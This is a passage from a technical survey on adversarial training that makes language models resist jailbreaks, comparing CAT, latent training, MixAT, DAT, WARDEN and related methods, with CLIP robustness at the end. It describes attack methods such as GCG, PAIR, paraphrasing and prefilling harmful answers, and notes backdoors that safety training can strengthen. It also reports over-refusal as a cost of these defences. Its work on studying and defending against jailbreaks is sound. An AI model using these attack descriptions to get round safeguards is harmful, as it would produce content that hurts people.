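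Both versions preserve normal behaviour only on the kinds of request in the ordinary data. Most of the experiments below use UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. If UltraChat contains few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a model can learn to refuse such harmless requests with little increase in its training loss.

### Searching over tokens

The most direct inner search is over real text. In an early attempt, Jain and colleagues trained a model on a set of harmful prompts that stayed fixed as the model changed. Mazeika and colleagues' method, R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defence), instead searches for new attacks during training. It uses GCG, which searches for tokens that, when added to a request, make the harmful answer more likely.

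Searching over real text takes a lot of computation, as with word substitutions. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for one adversarial example, compared with 10 of each for their own search over embeddings. R2D2 reduces this computation by updating its adversarial texts only every few training steps, but training a model with seven billion weights still took 16 hours on eight GPUs.

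R2D2 defends very well against GCG, the search it trains on, but much less well against PAP, which paraphrases harmful requests persuasively. *MixAT* (2025) tested it on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, using 40 harmful requests. R2D2 reduced GCG's success rate from 85% to 0%, but PAP's only from 87.5% to 65%.

### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the search over tokens by perturbing embeddings, as FreeLB and SMART did for classifiers. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), differs in that the adversary aims for a particular harmful answer:

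1. Convert a batch of harmful requests into embeddings.
2. Take ten gradient steps on the change δ to make the harmful answers more likely, keeping the change to each token's embedding within a Euclidean length ε.
3. Compute the refusal loss at the changed embeddings and the ordinary loss on a batch of unchanged conversations.
4. Update the weights to lower the sum of the two losses, then discard δ.

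They set ε to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average size of an embedding. To save memory, they kept the original weights fixed and trained small added matrices, a technique called LoRA.

A variant called CAPO drops the ordinary data. It builds on preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another relative to an earlier version of itself. Write p₀ for the original model's probabilities on the unperturbed request. CAPO computes

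h = log [ p(refusal | x + δ) / p₀(refusal | x) ] − log [ p(harmful answer | x + δ) / p₀(harmful answer | x) ]

and minimises (h − 1/(2β))², where β is a setting. In the example above, h is ln(0.20/0.90) − ln(0.30/0.01) = −4.91. With β = 0.25 the target is 2, so training raises h until the refusal's probability, divided by the harmful answer's, is e² ≈ 7.4 times as large as in the original model. It then stops, because a larger h would raise the loss again. A smaller β sets a higher target, and in the experiments this gave more robustness and less usefulness.

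The next table gives results for two of the five models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request, and AutoDAN also produces whole prompts. The 40 harmless requests are simple and are phrased as commands, as the harmful requests in the training data are.

| Model and training | Harmless requests answered (%) | GCG success (%) | AutoDAN success (%) | PAIR success (%) |
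|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 97.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 40 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 65 | 5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 100 | 87.5 | 65 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 100 | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 64 | 20 | 0 | 7.5 |

On Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, CAT gave good protection against GCG and AutoDAN but little or none against PAIR. CAPO did much better against PAIR. It caused fewer refusals of harmless requests than CAT on Phi-3-mini, but many more on Mistral-7B. CAPO's loss does not measure answers to harmless requests, so it protects them only indirectly, by keeping the model close to the original on harmful requests.

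These gains depend on the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO without them on Gemma, a model with two billion weights, robustness did not improve. Using a single large step instead of ten gave about the same robustness but a slightly less useful model. By their count, training with R2D2 took 299 times as many passes as training with CAPO.

Small tests like these can be unreliable. On Zephyr-7B, Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests with R2D2 and 10% with CAT, though their chart shows 60% and 0%. *MixAT* tested the released versions of both models and measured 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT, which reverses the ranking. Modest differences between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better until other groups reproduce them.

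### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations. Split the model into early layers f, which turn a prompt into activations, and later layers g, which turn these into an answer. The outer step minimises

L( g(f(x) + δ), y )

with δ limited in Euclidean length. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used it to remove trojans (also called backdoors) and to resist kinds of attack left out of training. In neither case did they use examples that elicit the failure. The idea, as *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains, is that a perturbation of the activations may set off a hidden failure directly, so nobody has to find the input that would normally cause it.

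In the original version, the adversary tries to move the model away from its correct answer in any direction. Sheshadri and colleagues instead had the adversary move the model towards a specific harmful answer. Untargeted training did about as well as this targeted training against some attacks and much worse against others. A perturbation that only disrupts the refusal may produce nonsense, and training against nonsense teaches the model little about harmful answers.

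They ran PGD on the activations at four evenly spaced layers, with a separate perturbation limit for each layer, and changed only the prompt positions. The adversary minimised the refusal loss with the harmful answer and the refusal swapped, so its objective included the refusal term that CAT's search leaves out.

On Llama-3-8B, Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with a search over embeddings. The strongest of their six attacks succeeded on 48.8% of requests with the original model, 13.5% after refusal training without an adversary and 6.8% after the combined training. The corresponding rates for PAIR were 8.9%, 14.3% and 3.3%. After the combined training, the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. They estimate that in some cases most of the answers their automatic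 judge counted as harmful were not, so the true success rates may be lower.

The Llama-3 experiment cannot show how much each of the two searches contributed. On Llama-2-7B, where the embedding search was also tested alone, adding the latent search gave the best average robustness. It also raised the share of harmless requests answered from 94.4% to 96.2%, but this difference is within the uncertainty. Compared with R2D2, the combined method used over 700 times fewer passes but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours, which are the more practical measure.

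Sheshadri and colleagues also used targeted latent training to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger. Ordinary adversarial training is poorly suited to this problem because its search may never find the trigger. They cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which such training strengthened a backdoor.

### Paraphrases and embeddings together

*MixAT* adds paraphrases to the perturbation set. In half of the training batches, the embedding search starts from a paraphrase of the harmful request, and in the other half from the request itself. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases, the perturbation set for the first half is

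{ x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

A simpler version, DualAT, trains separately on paraphrases and on perturbed requests, so it never perturbs a paraphrase. The same distinction arose for images, where the union of two sets of changes left out mixtures of the two.

*MixAT* counts a request as broken if any of the paper's attacks succeeds, or if the plain request does. On Zephyr-7B, all 40 requests were broken with the original model, compared with 77.5% after training on paraphrases alone, 67.5% after CAT, 22.5% after DualAT and 15.0% after mixed training (12.5% according to the text of the paper). On Llama-3-8B, the figures were 37.5% for DualAT and 25.0% for mixed training. Combining paraphrases with embedding changes therefore helps a lot, but the further advantage of perturbing the paraphrases themselves rests on a difference of three to five requests.

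Both models remained most vulnerable to GCG. Adding GCG examples to a tenth of the training data lowered the share of requests on which attacks succeeded to 7.5% on Zephyr-7B, but training took 16 hours instead of about two on the same GPU.

The adversary also has to adapt to the model as it trains. When *MixAT* generated all its adversarial examples in advance from the original model, the share of broken requests rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. This is good evidence for discarding old perturbations after each update, which is the last step of the general training loop.

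### Target-free latent training

A targeted search needs a harmful answer to aim for, and most datasets supply one fixed answer per request. Real jailbreaks produce many kinds of harmful answer, such as role-play, computer code or text in another language. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, remove the target and search for many different perturbations at once:

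1. Start with 64 random directions, each of length one.
2. Add each direction, multiplied by a fixed strength, to the activations at layer 10 for a batch of eight harmful requests.
3. Measure how far the activations at layer 20 move, and average this shift over the eight requests.
4. Adjust the directions to make the 64 average shifts large and different from each other, and repeat for ten steps.
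5. Train the model to refuse the harmful requests under all these directions, and to stay close to its original answers on harmless requests under the same directions.

Step 4 maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix whose columns are the 64 shifts. If two shifts of length 3 point the same way, the only nonzero singular value is √18, so the nuclear norm is 4.24. If they are at right angles, both singular values are 3 and the norm is 6. A longer shift raises the norm in either case. If a direction moves each request differently, its shifts cancel when step 3 averages over the requests.

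The search does not measure harm directly, so it relies on the assumption that a large, consistent shift on harmful requests will move the model from refusing to complying. In one trace of the search, the share of answers that an automatic judge scored as harmful rose from 17% to 72% after two steps, so the assumption held well on that model.

Chen and colleagues tested seven attacks on each of three models, and an automatic judge scored harmful compliance from 0 to 100. On Qwen2.5-7B, the GCG score was 49.9 for the original model, 6.9 after targeted latent training and 1.3 after target-free training. The gap between the two training methods was larger for an attack that hides requests in code, where the scores were 23.3, 19.9 and 6.3, in the same order. This fits the claim that variety helps, since some of the learned directions made the model answer in code.

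A further experiment on Qwen separated the effect of the directions' variety from the effect of their number. Training on the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions gave the same robustness as training on all 512. Ordinary refusal training, with no perturbations, reached the lowest training loss but left the model much more vulnerable.

The search takes about 0.012 seconds per direction, compared with 0.85 seconds for targeted latent training. Searching for 64 directions takes 0.77 seconds, about as long as one targeted search, but needs roughly 64 times the activation memory. The strength also needs tuning, and Chen and colleagues used 15 for Qwen and 1.5 for the other two models. They acknowledge that adding fixed directions explores only a small region around the model's normal activations, and that real jailbreaks may lie outside it.

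### Why perturbed embeddings can help against real text

Most perturbed embeddings match no token, so no user could type them. The perturbation set also doesn't contain the embeddings of every jailbreak, so a low robust loss does not guarantee protection against them all. Jailbreaks usually add or replace many tokens, whereas CAT keeps the length of the request fixed and moves each embedding by at most a tenth of an embedding's typical size.

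A more plausible explanation is that the later layers receive only vectors, which a perturbation and a real jailbreak may change in similar ways. Training the model to refuse under one would then also help under the other. Some evidence supports this. Xhonneux and colleagues trained versions of Gemma with different settings and found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under an embedding attack and the loss under GCG, although the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was computed from only four models. *MixAT* found that paraphrases with perturbed embeddings were closer to GCG prompts than other training examples were. This is suggestive but does not show that the closeness causes the robustness.

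The transfer also has limits. Most harmful requests in the training data are commands. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models and the R2D2 model often refused a request phrased as a command but accepted it as a polite question, whether or not it was harmful. The models had partly learned to refuse a grammatical form, which is an example of coverage error.

### A theory from in-context learning

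Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the first theoretical account of the transfer. They study a setting simple enough to solve, using a linear transformer with a single attention layer and no softmax. Each prompt lists N worked examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) followed by a new input, and the model has to predict y for that input from the examples alone. Each yᵢ is a linear function of xᵢ, and the function changes from prompt to prompt.

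An embedding matrix W first maps each xᵢ to a vector. During training, the adversary moves each of these vectors by up to ε. At test time it instead changes the last M of the original inputs xᵢ by up to ρ each, which stands in for a jailbreak that adds text to a prompt. Fu and Wang replace the training loss with an upper bound that they can minimise exactly, and prove that the solution has a robust risk of at most

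C₁ (1 + Mρ²/N²) Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger training radius ε lowers the bound, so perturbing the embeddings during training can protect against changes to the inputs.

The bound is also lower when the singular values are similar. With ε = 0.5, the fraction is 2/1.0625 ≈ 1.9 when both singular values are 1, and 16.0625/0.125 = 128.5 when they are 2 and 0.5. Fu and Wang's method, ER-CAT, therefore adds to CAT a penalty equal to the sum of squared differences between each singular value and their mean. The penalty is 0 for the first pair and 1.125 for the second.

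Experiments on six language models gave mixed results. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over five attempts per prompt, and win rates, or how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older model.

| Model | GCG, CAT (%) | GCG, ER-CAT (%) | Win rate, original (%) | Win rate, CAT (%) | Win rate, ER-CAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6 | 16.4 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
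| Mistral-7B | 7.4 | 7.6 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6 | 15.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 2.4 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 | 16.8 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 18.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

ER-CAT made Vicuna and Mistral more useful and Llama-2 more robust, but it sharply lowered Llama-3.1's win rate. ER-CAT's penalty may not explain the gains, because Fu and Wang also gave the refusal loss a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT, compared with 0.5 in CAT, and a lower weight could by itself make a model more useful. Varying the penalty's strength from 0.2 to 1.0 had little consistent effect on the two models where they tried it. They suspect that the optimiser's rescaling of gradients hid the change.

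The theory's setting also differs from that of a chat model. Its adversary tries to make a numerical prediction less accurate, while real attackers try to obtain harmful text. Its test-time changes are continuous, so the bound covers the step from embeddings to continuous inputs but not the step to discrete tokens. The singular values are those of the trained matrix and may change with ε. With ε = 0.05, as in the experiments, ε⁴ is about 0.000006, which barely changes the fraction unless the smallest singular value is also very small.

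Another problem is that, by the formula for the trained model's prediction, the prediction shrinks towards zero for every prompt if ε grows while the embedding matrix stays fixed. This is equivalent to a chat model refusing everything. An adversary cannot change a constant prediction, so the first part of the bound vanishes, while the error from ignoring the input is hidden in C₂.

### The cost in refused requests

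Several of these methods make models refuse many harmless requests. *MixAT* measured this with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to reveal excessive refusal. The table gives the share of requests that each model answered. *MixAT* retrained the CAT and latent models using public code, and used the released R2D2 model.

| Training | Zephyr-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-14B (%) | Qwen2.5-32B (%) |
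|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.8 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 33.6 | – | – | – |
| CAT | 50.0 | 48.4 | 52.4 | 42.0 |
| Latent, with divergence penalty | 93.2 | 84.4 | 78.8 | – |
| Paraphrases only | 94.0 | 84.4 | 71.6 | 92.0 |
| MixAT | 74.0 | 40.0 | 40.4 | 47.2 |

Mixed training made three of the four models refuse more than half of these harmless requests. The latent models answered many more, but at least one attack still worked on 97.5% of harmful requests for Zephyr-7B and 75% for Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 15% for both under mixed training.

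Easier tests can miss the problem. The CAT version of Zephyr-7B answered 95% of the 40 simple commands that Xhonneux and colleagues wrote, but only half of the XSTest prompts. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU can miss it altogether, because evaluators usually run them without the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's turn in a conversation. In the same study, the R2D2 model scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above the original Zephyr's 60.3%, but answered only 42.5% of the simple commands in chat.

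On two of three models, target-free training increased refusals of harmless requests less than targeted latent training did. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Llama-3-8B refused 10.0% before training, 38.4% after targeted latent training and 19.5% after target-free training. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 5.6%, 21.5% and 12.5%. On Mistral-7B, some of the other latent methods led to slightly fewer refusals. Chen and colleagues included 1,000 other OR-Bench requests in their training data, so the models may refuse harmless requests of a different style more often.

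A developer can also adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training. *MixAT* multiplied the added LoRA matrices by factors from 0 to 1.5, where 0 restores the original Zephyr-7B and 1 gives the fully trained model. Factors between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness, but above 1 the model began to refuse far too often.

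## Comparative tests on language models: weak search or missing prompts

Adversarially trained language models still fail on some simple inputs. Hu and colleagues point to harmful requests put into the past tense or translated into a less common language. The inner search may be looking for the wrong kind of change. *MixAT* argues that perturbed embeddings miss some weaknesses that attacks on real text exploit. Hu and colleagues instead attribute the failures to training data that lack whole kinds of prompt, which no search around the existing prompts would reach.

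The two explanations correspond to search error and coverage error, which together make up the part of the population robust risk that the search did not find:

population robust risk = average loss the search found + search error + coverage error

Suppose the search finds an average loss of 0.3, the true worst-case average around the training prompts is 0.5, and the population robust risk is 1.6. Search error is then 0.2 and coverage error is 1.1, so a perfect search would close only 0.2 of the 1.3 gap between the loss found and the population robust risk.

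### Prompts written backwards from harmful answers

Hu and colleagues try to reduce both errors with distributional adversarial training (DAT). Most language models write from left to right, so they predict an answer from a prompt. DAT needs the reverse, a variety of prompts that could lead to a given harmful answer. It gets them from a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage:

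1. Take one of 100 harmful behaviours, fix the text of an answer that complies, and have the diffusion model write 1,000 prompts to precede it.
2. Try each prompt on the model to be trained, and keep the 16 whose answers an automatic judge scores as most harmful.
3. Run continuous adversarial training on the resulting 1,600 prompts.
4. Penalise changes in the model's predictions on ordinary conversations.

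This is the usual min-max objective with the penalty from step 4 added and the outer average taken over the harmful answers and the generator's prompts for each answer. The embedding search still supplies the inner maximum.

### The fidelity bound

Hu and colleagues prove that the population robust risk and the risk under the generator's prompts differ by at most 2Mε. M is a limit on the size of the robust loss, and ε is the total variation distance between the generator's prompts for a harmful answer and the prompts that precede that answer in real language, averaged over harmful answers. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If M = 5 and ε = 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 1.

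The theorem assumes that ε is small. Hu and colleagues do not measure ε, and their filter makes it large for the prompts they train on. Keeping 16 prompts out of 1,000 puts the filtered set at a total variation distance of 1 − 16/1,000 = 0.984 from the full sample. Even with a perfect generator, the bound for the filtered prompts would be about 1.97M, close to the 2M bound that holds for any two distributions.

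Two other conditions are doubtful. The refusal loss has no natural limit, so M exists only if one clips the loss. Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs from their training code because doing so improved robustness. The theorem also assumes that harmful answers are drawn from the whole population, while the training set covers 100 behaviours. The theorem explains why a good generator might help, but it gives no useful guarantee for the trained models.

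### The comparison

Hu and colleagues tested the models on 100 other harmful behaviours with five types of attack:

- token search, which uses gradients to find text to add to a request;
- rewriting, in which a second language model revises the request up to 20 times;
- random edits, which scramble words and change characters in 1,000 copies;
- repeated sampling, which draws 1,000 answers to the plain request;
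- generated prompts, 1,024 of them per behaviour from a diffusion model.

The table shows the percentage of behaviours on which each attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B. The last column shows the percentage of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered. The MixAT model is the version also trained on token-search examples.

| Training | Token search | Rewriting | Random edits | Repeated sampling | Generated prompts | Any attack | Harmless answered |
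|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Continuous | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Latent | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Varied prompts alone | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

Attacks still succeeded on 88% of behaviours after either continuous adversarial training or training on varied prompts alone. The continuously trained model resisted random edits but failed on generated prompts, and the model trained only on varied prompts did the opposite. DAT combines the two methods and removes most of both weaknesses. This is good evidence that neither a better inner search nor more varied prompts can make up for the lack of the other.

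On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack worked on 18% of behaviours after DAT, 75% after MixAT and 93% after continuous training. This comparison is less controlled, because DAT used 40 inner steps on Qwen and continuous training used 20. The settings for Llama also differ in learning rate, batch size and the weight on ordinary data, although Hu and colleagues say they matched the number of updates.

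DAT makes models refuse many more harmless requests. The share answered fell from 66.0% to 46.4% on Llama and from 74.8% to 46.4% on Qwen. On Llama, continuous training alone caused the same drop, so the varied prompts did not add to it. On Qwen, continuous training alone lowered the share to 54.4%. These figures are comparable only within one paper, because *MixAT* measured 98% for the original Llama model on the same 250 requests.

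### More prompts or better prompts

Hu and colleagues varied the number of generated prompts per behaviour on Llama. The generated-prompt attack succeeded on 54% of behaviours with one prompt and 22% with 16. The share of harmless requests answered stayed at about 40%. These results fit Schmidt and colleagues' argument that robust learning needs more data.

The kind of prompt seems to matter about as much as the number. Continuous training had a rate of 88% with the dataset's own requests, so using one generated prompt per behaviour accounts for roughly half of the fall to 22% with 16 prompts. This estimate is rough because the main table gives 32% for what Hu and colleagues describe as the same 16-prompt model.

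Training on the 16 least effective prompts out of each 1,000 gave less protection than training on the 16 most effective. At a similar level of compliance with harmless requests, the generated-prompt attack failed on 39% of behaviours with the least effective prompts and 78% with the most effective. The added prompts therefore have to be ones that obtain harmful answers, not just any text from the generator.

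### How much depends on one attack

On Llama, DAT's whole advantage over MixAT comes from generated prompts. The combined success rate of the other four attacks must lie between the highest single rate and the sum of all four. That range is 4% to 10% for MixAT and 8% to 18% for DAT, so DAT was probably slightly worse against these attacks. On Qwen, the range is 5% to 7% for MixAT and 5% to 8% for DAT.

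The generated-prompt attack uses the same kind of generator that wrote DAT's training data. The harmful behaviours differ, but the prompts may share a style, and a model could learn to refuse that style. This is probably not the full explanation, because ineffective prompts from the same generator helped much less. Effective prompts may still have a recognisable style of their own.

Another experiment shows how much a match between training and test attacks can matter. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B twice with identical code, changing only the attack prompts. One set came from a rewriting attack and the other from an attacker model that had learned its own strategies. The model trained on the rewriting attack improved sharply against rewriting but much less against other types of attack. Its average harmfulness score over five attack types fell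 by 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for the other model.

The number of attempts also makes the results look more dramatic. If each generated prompt worked independently with probability 0.002, then 1,024 prompts would break 87% of behaviours. At a probability of 0.0004, they would break 34%. A fall like DAT's could therefore mean that each prompt is five times less likely to work, which is a real improvement but still leaves an attacker who can try many prompts with a fair chance of success.

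### A re-test of the released models

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, tested the released DAT models on the same 100 behaviours with their own attack code. They also tested released models with latent training and with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful content. The table compares their success rates, in per cent, with those of Hu and colleagues.

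| Model | Any attack, original | Any attack, re-test | Rewriting, original | Rewriting, re-test | Generated prompts, original | Generated prompts, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAT, Llama-3-8B | 36 | 47 | 8 | 38 | 32 | 15 |
| DAT, Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 44 | 0 | 35 | 14 | 11 |
| Latent, Llama-3-8B | 94 | 96 | 15 | 56 | 94 | 92 |
| Circuit breakers, Llama-3-8B | 94 | 98 | 9 | 48 | 92 | 92 |

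Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute the higher totals for DAT to their stronger rewriting attack. The 0% on Qwen in the original test was mostly due to a weak attack. DAT still does much better overall than these two defences, so its ranking above them held in an independent test.

The rewriting attack does not use a diffusion model, so its results help show whether DAT's advantage depends on a match between training and test prompts. DAT's 38% on Llama is better than latent training's 56%, which suggests that some of its robustness carries over to other kinds of prompt. Its ten-point lead over circuit breakers could be chance, since the test used only 100 behaviours. Both leads are much smaller than the 77-point lead on prompts generated by the same diffusion model that DAT uses.

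This test used already trained models and left out MixAT and continuous training, DAT's closest rivals. A stronger test would retrain DAT from scratch and compare it with MixAT on varied prompts written by people or a different kind of model.

### A search with no limit

Hu and colleagues describe the radius of the perturbation set as infinite (their code uses 10⁷) and limit only the number of search steps. This means they don't have to tune a radius, and the choice does not favour DAT because they treat continuous training the same way. But it makes the inner maximum hard to interpret.

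If δ can be any vector, the adversary can turn a prompt's embeddings x into any other sequence of embeddings of the same length. The maximum over δ is then the same for all prompts of a given length, so the objective, taken literally, would not depend on which of them the generator wrote. But the choice of prompts strongly affected robustness, so the search must stop long before it reaches that maximum.

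DAT lowers the loss at the points that 20 or 40 gradient steps reach from each prompt. If each step changes a coordinate by at most 0.1, 20 steps can move it by at most 2. The points reached within that region also depend on the gradients, and hence on the current weights. No fixed perturbation set describes these points, so Danskin's theorem does not apply directly. Search error also has no clear value, because there is no definite maximum to compare with. More steps make the search more thorough but also extend its reach, and an experiment that varies only the number of steps cannot separate these effects.

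DAT can still work in practice. The results support the claim that a short embedding search from varied prompts improves resistance to several attacks, but they do not show that the model is safe throughout any stated region around those prompts.

### Reweighting the existing examples

WARDEN, from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keeps the same training prompts and the same inner search but gives harder examples more weight. Write Pₙ for the training data with equal weights and Q for the same data with new weights. The objective is

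min over θ of max over Q with KL(Q ‖ Pₙ) ≤ ε of [ average of L under Q − κ KL(Q ‖ Pₙ) ]

Here L is the loss after the embedding search, ε limits how far the weights can move, and κ sets a further penalty for moving them. The inner maximum over Q equals

min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λε + (λ + κ) log( average of exp(L / (λ + κ)) under Pₙ ) ]

so training needs only one extra number, λ. Each example's weight is proportional to exp(L / (λ + κ)). With losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, the last example gets 29% of the weight if λ + κ = 10 and 71% if λ + κ = 1. The limit ε restrains this: at ε = 0.1, a common setting in the experiments, no choice of Q can give that example more than about 46%.

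WARDEN cannot add a prompt that the data lack. The Kullback–Leibler divergence contains the ratio of Q to Pₙ, which is infinite for any prompt with weight in Q and none in Pₙ. No divergence ball of finite size therefore includes a distribution that gives weight to a missing prompt, however harmful that prompt may be. The same is true of every divergence in the paper's general version, as the paper defines them. The transport distance of Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, lets the adversary move data to new points for a penalty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that WARDEN inherits the coverage of its data. It can help with kinds of prompt that are rare in the training set, but not with absent ones.

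Their tests used 40 harmful requests and averaged the success rates of four attack types: plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, automated search over whole prompts, and token search. The table gives results for the version that solves for λ at every step. CAT is continuous training with ordinary data, and CAPO is the variant without that data.

| Model and base method | Attack success, base (%) | Attack success, WARDEN (%) | Harmless answered, base (%) | Harmless answered, WARDEN (%) |
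|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 47.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0 | 5.8 | 100 | 95 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6 | 6.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5 | 6.3 | 90 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3 | 4.5 | 100 | 100 |

The gain on Mistral with CAPO is large and has little downside. On Zephyr with CAPO, the model stopped answering half of the harmless requests, which could by itself explain the lower attack success rate. The gains over CAT are only a few points, and two training runs of the same method can differ by that much. On Llama-3-8B, the released CAT model had a lower average attack success rate than WARDEN (1.3% versus 4.5%), but it answered only 85% of the harmless requests.

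WARDEN also needs careful tuning. On Mistral with CAPO, fixing λ at 5 gave a success rate of 53.6%, worse than with no reweighting. None of the four tests used prompts from a diffusion model, so the scores cannot be compared with DAT's.

### Answers that the loss leaves out

The data can lack answers as well as prompts. DAT's refusal loss scores only two answers per prompt, so it does not directly train how the model continues from any other opening. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested this by giving the model the first few tokens of a harmful answer and letting it continue. After eight such tokens, the DAT version of Qwen no longer refused directly. It mostly produced broken text, such as one word repeated endlessly, and complied in a minority of cases.

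The model had learned to repeat one particular refusal more than it had learned to refuse in general. Of 100,000 sampled answers to plain harmful requests, 99.66% were identical. Compared with the original model, it was more likely to answer such requests with its usual refusal and far less likely to refuse in other words.

Adversarial self-distillation trains on the answers that the model gives under attack. A frozen copy of the model receives the request without the attack and gives next-token probabilities at every point in the answer. Training moves the attacked model towards these probabilities, so it can learn to abandon a harmful answer partway through. The share of behaviours that at least one attack broke was 14% on Qwen and 8% on Llama, compared with 44% and 47% for DAT in the same tests.

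The training attacks in this comparison also overlapped with the test attacks, covering every type tested on Llama and all but repeated sampling on Qwen. Each result comes from a single training run. Llama trained with the method answered 44.0% of harmless requests, about the same as with DAT (42.4%). Qwen trained with the method answered 31.2%, compared with 50.0% with DAT and 84.0% for the original model, and often refused harmless uses of words such as "kill".

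## Experiments on image-text models, speech and control

An attacker can make small continuous changes to the input of a language model that accepts images, which is not possible with text alone. The inner search can run over pixels, as it did for image classifiers, but the loss has to change because the output is a caption or an answer instead of one of a fixed set of labels. Speech recognition also has continuous inputs, and its label is a whole transcript. In control, the adversary's change at one moment affects every later input.

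### How CLIP matches images to captions

Most work on image-text models starts from CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million captioned images. One network encodes an image as a vector, and the other encodes a caption as a vector with the same number of coordinates. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between each image and its own caption, relative to the image's similarity to other captions in the batch and the caption's similarity to other images.

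In zero-shot classification, CLIP sorts images into classes it was never trained to label. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose caption vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. Suppose an image has the vector (0.8, 0.6), and the captions for dog and cat have (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, so the answer is dog. If a small change to the pixels moves the image's vector to (0.6, 0.8), the answer becomes cat.

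Larger vision-language models reuse CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA, for example, sends the image vectors through a small projection layer into a language model, which processes them together with the word embeddings. An attack on the encoder can therefore change everything the language model writes about a picture.

### TeCoA and FARE

Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, fine-tuned CLIP with a method called TeCoA. Write φ for the image encoder and t_k for the vector of class k's caption. TeCoA solves

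min over φ of Σ max over δ ∈ S of −log [ exp(cos(φ(x + δ), t_y)) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(x + δ), t_k)) ]

Mao and colleagues use ordinary adversarial training with cross-entropy, except that fixed caption vectors replace the classifier's last layer. They use PGD for the inner maximisation and report that robust accuracy rose by over 31 points on average across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues point out two weaknesses of TeCoA. It trains only against the captions of the ImageNet classes, so it can distort the encoder's output for anything else. Its loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length. If training changed (0.8, 0.6) to (8, 6), the loss would stay the same, but LLaVA, which uses the vector without normalising it, would receive an input ten times as long as the one it was trained on.

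Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor captions. It keeps a frozen copy φ₀ of the original encoder and solves

min over φ of Σ max over δ ∈ S of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

Moving the vector from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8) gives a loss of 0.08, and stretching it to (8, 6) gives a loss of 81. Since S includes δ = 0, minimising the loss also keeps the vectors of clean images near their old values. The two encoders are identical when training begins, so the gradient at δ = 0 is zero and the search has to start from a random point, as in TRADES.

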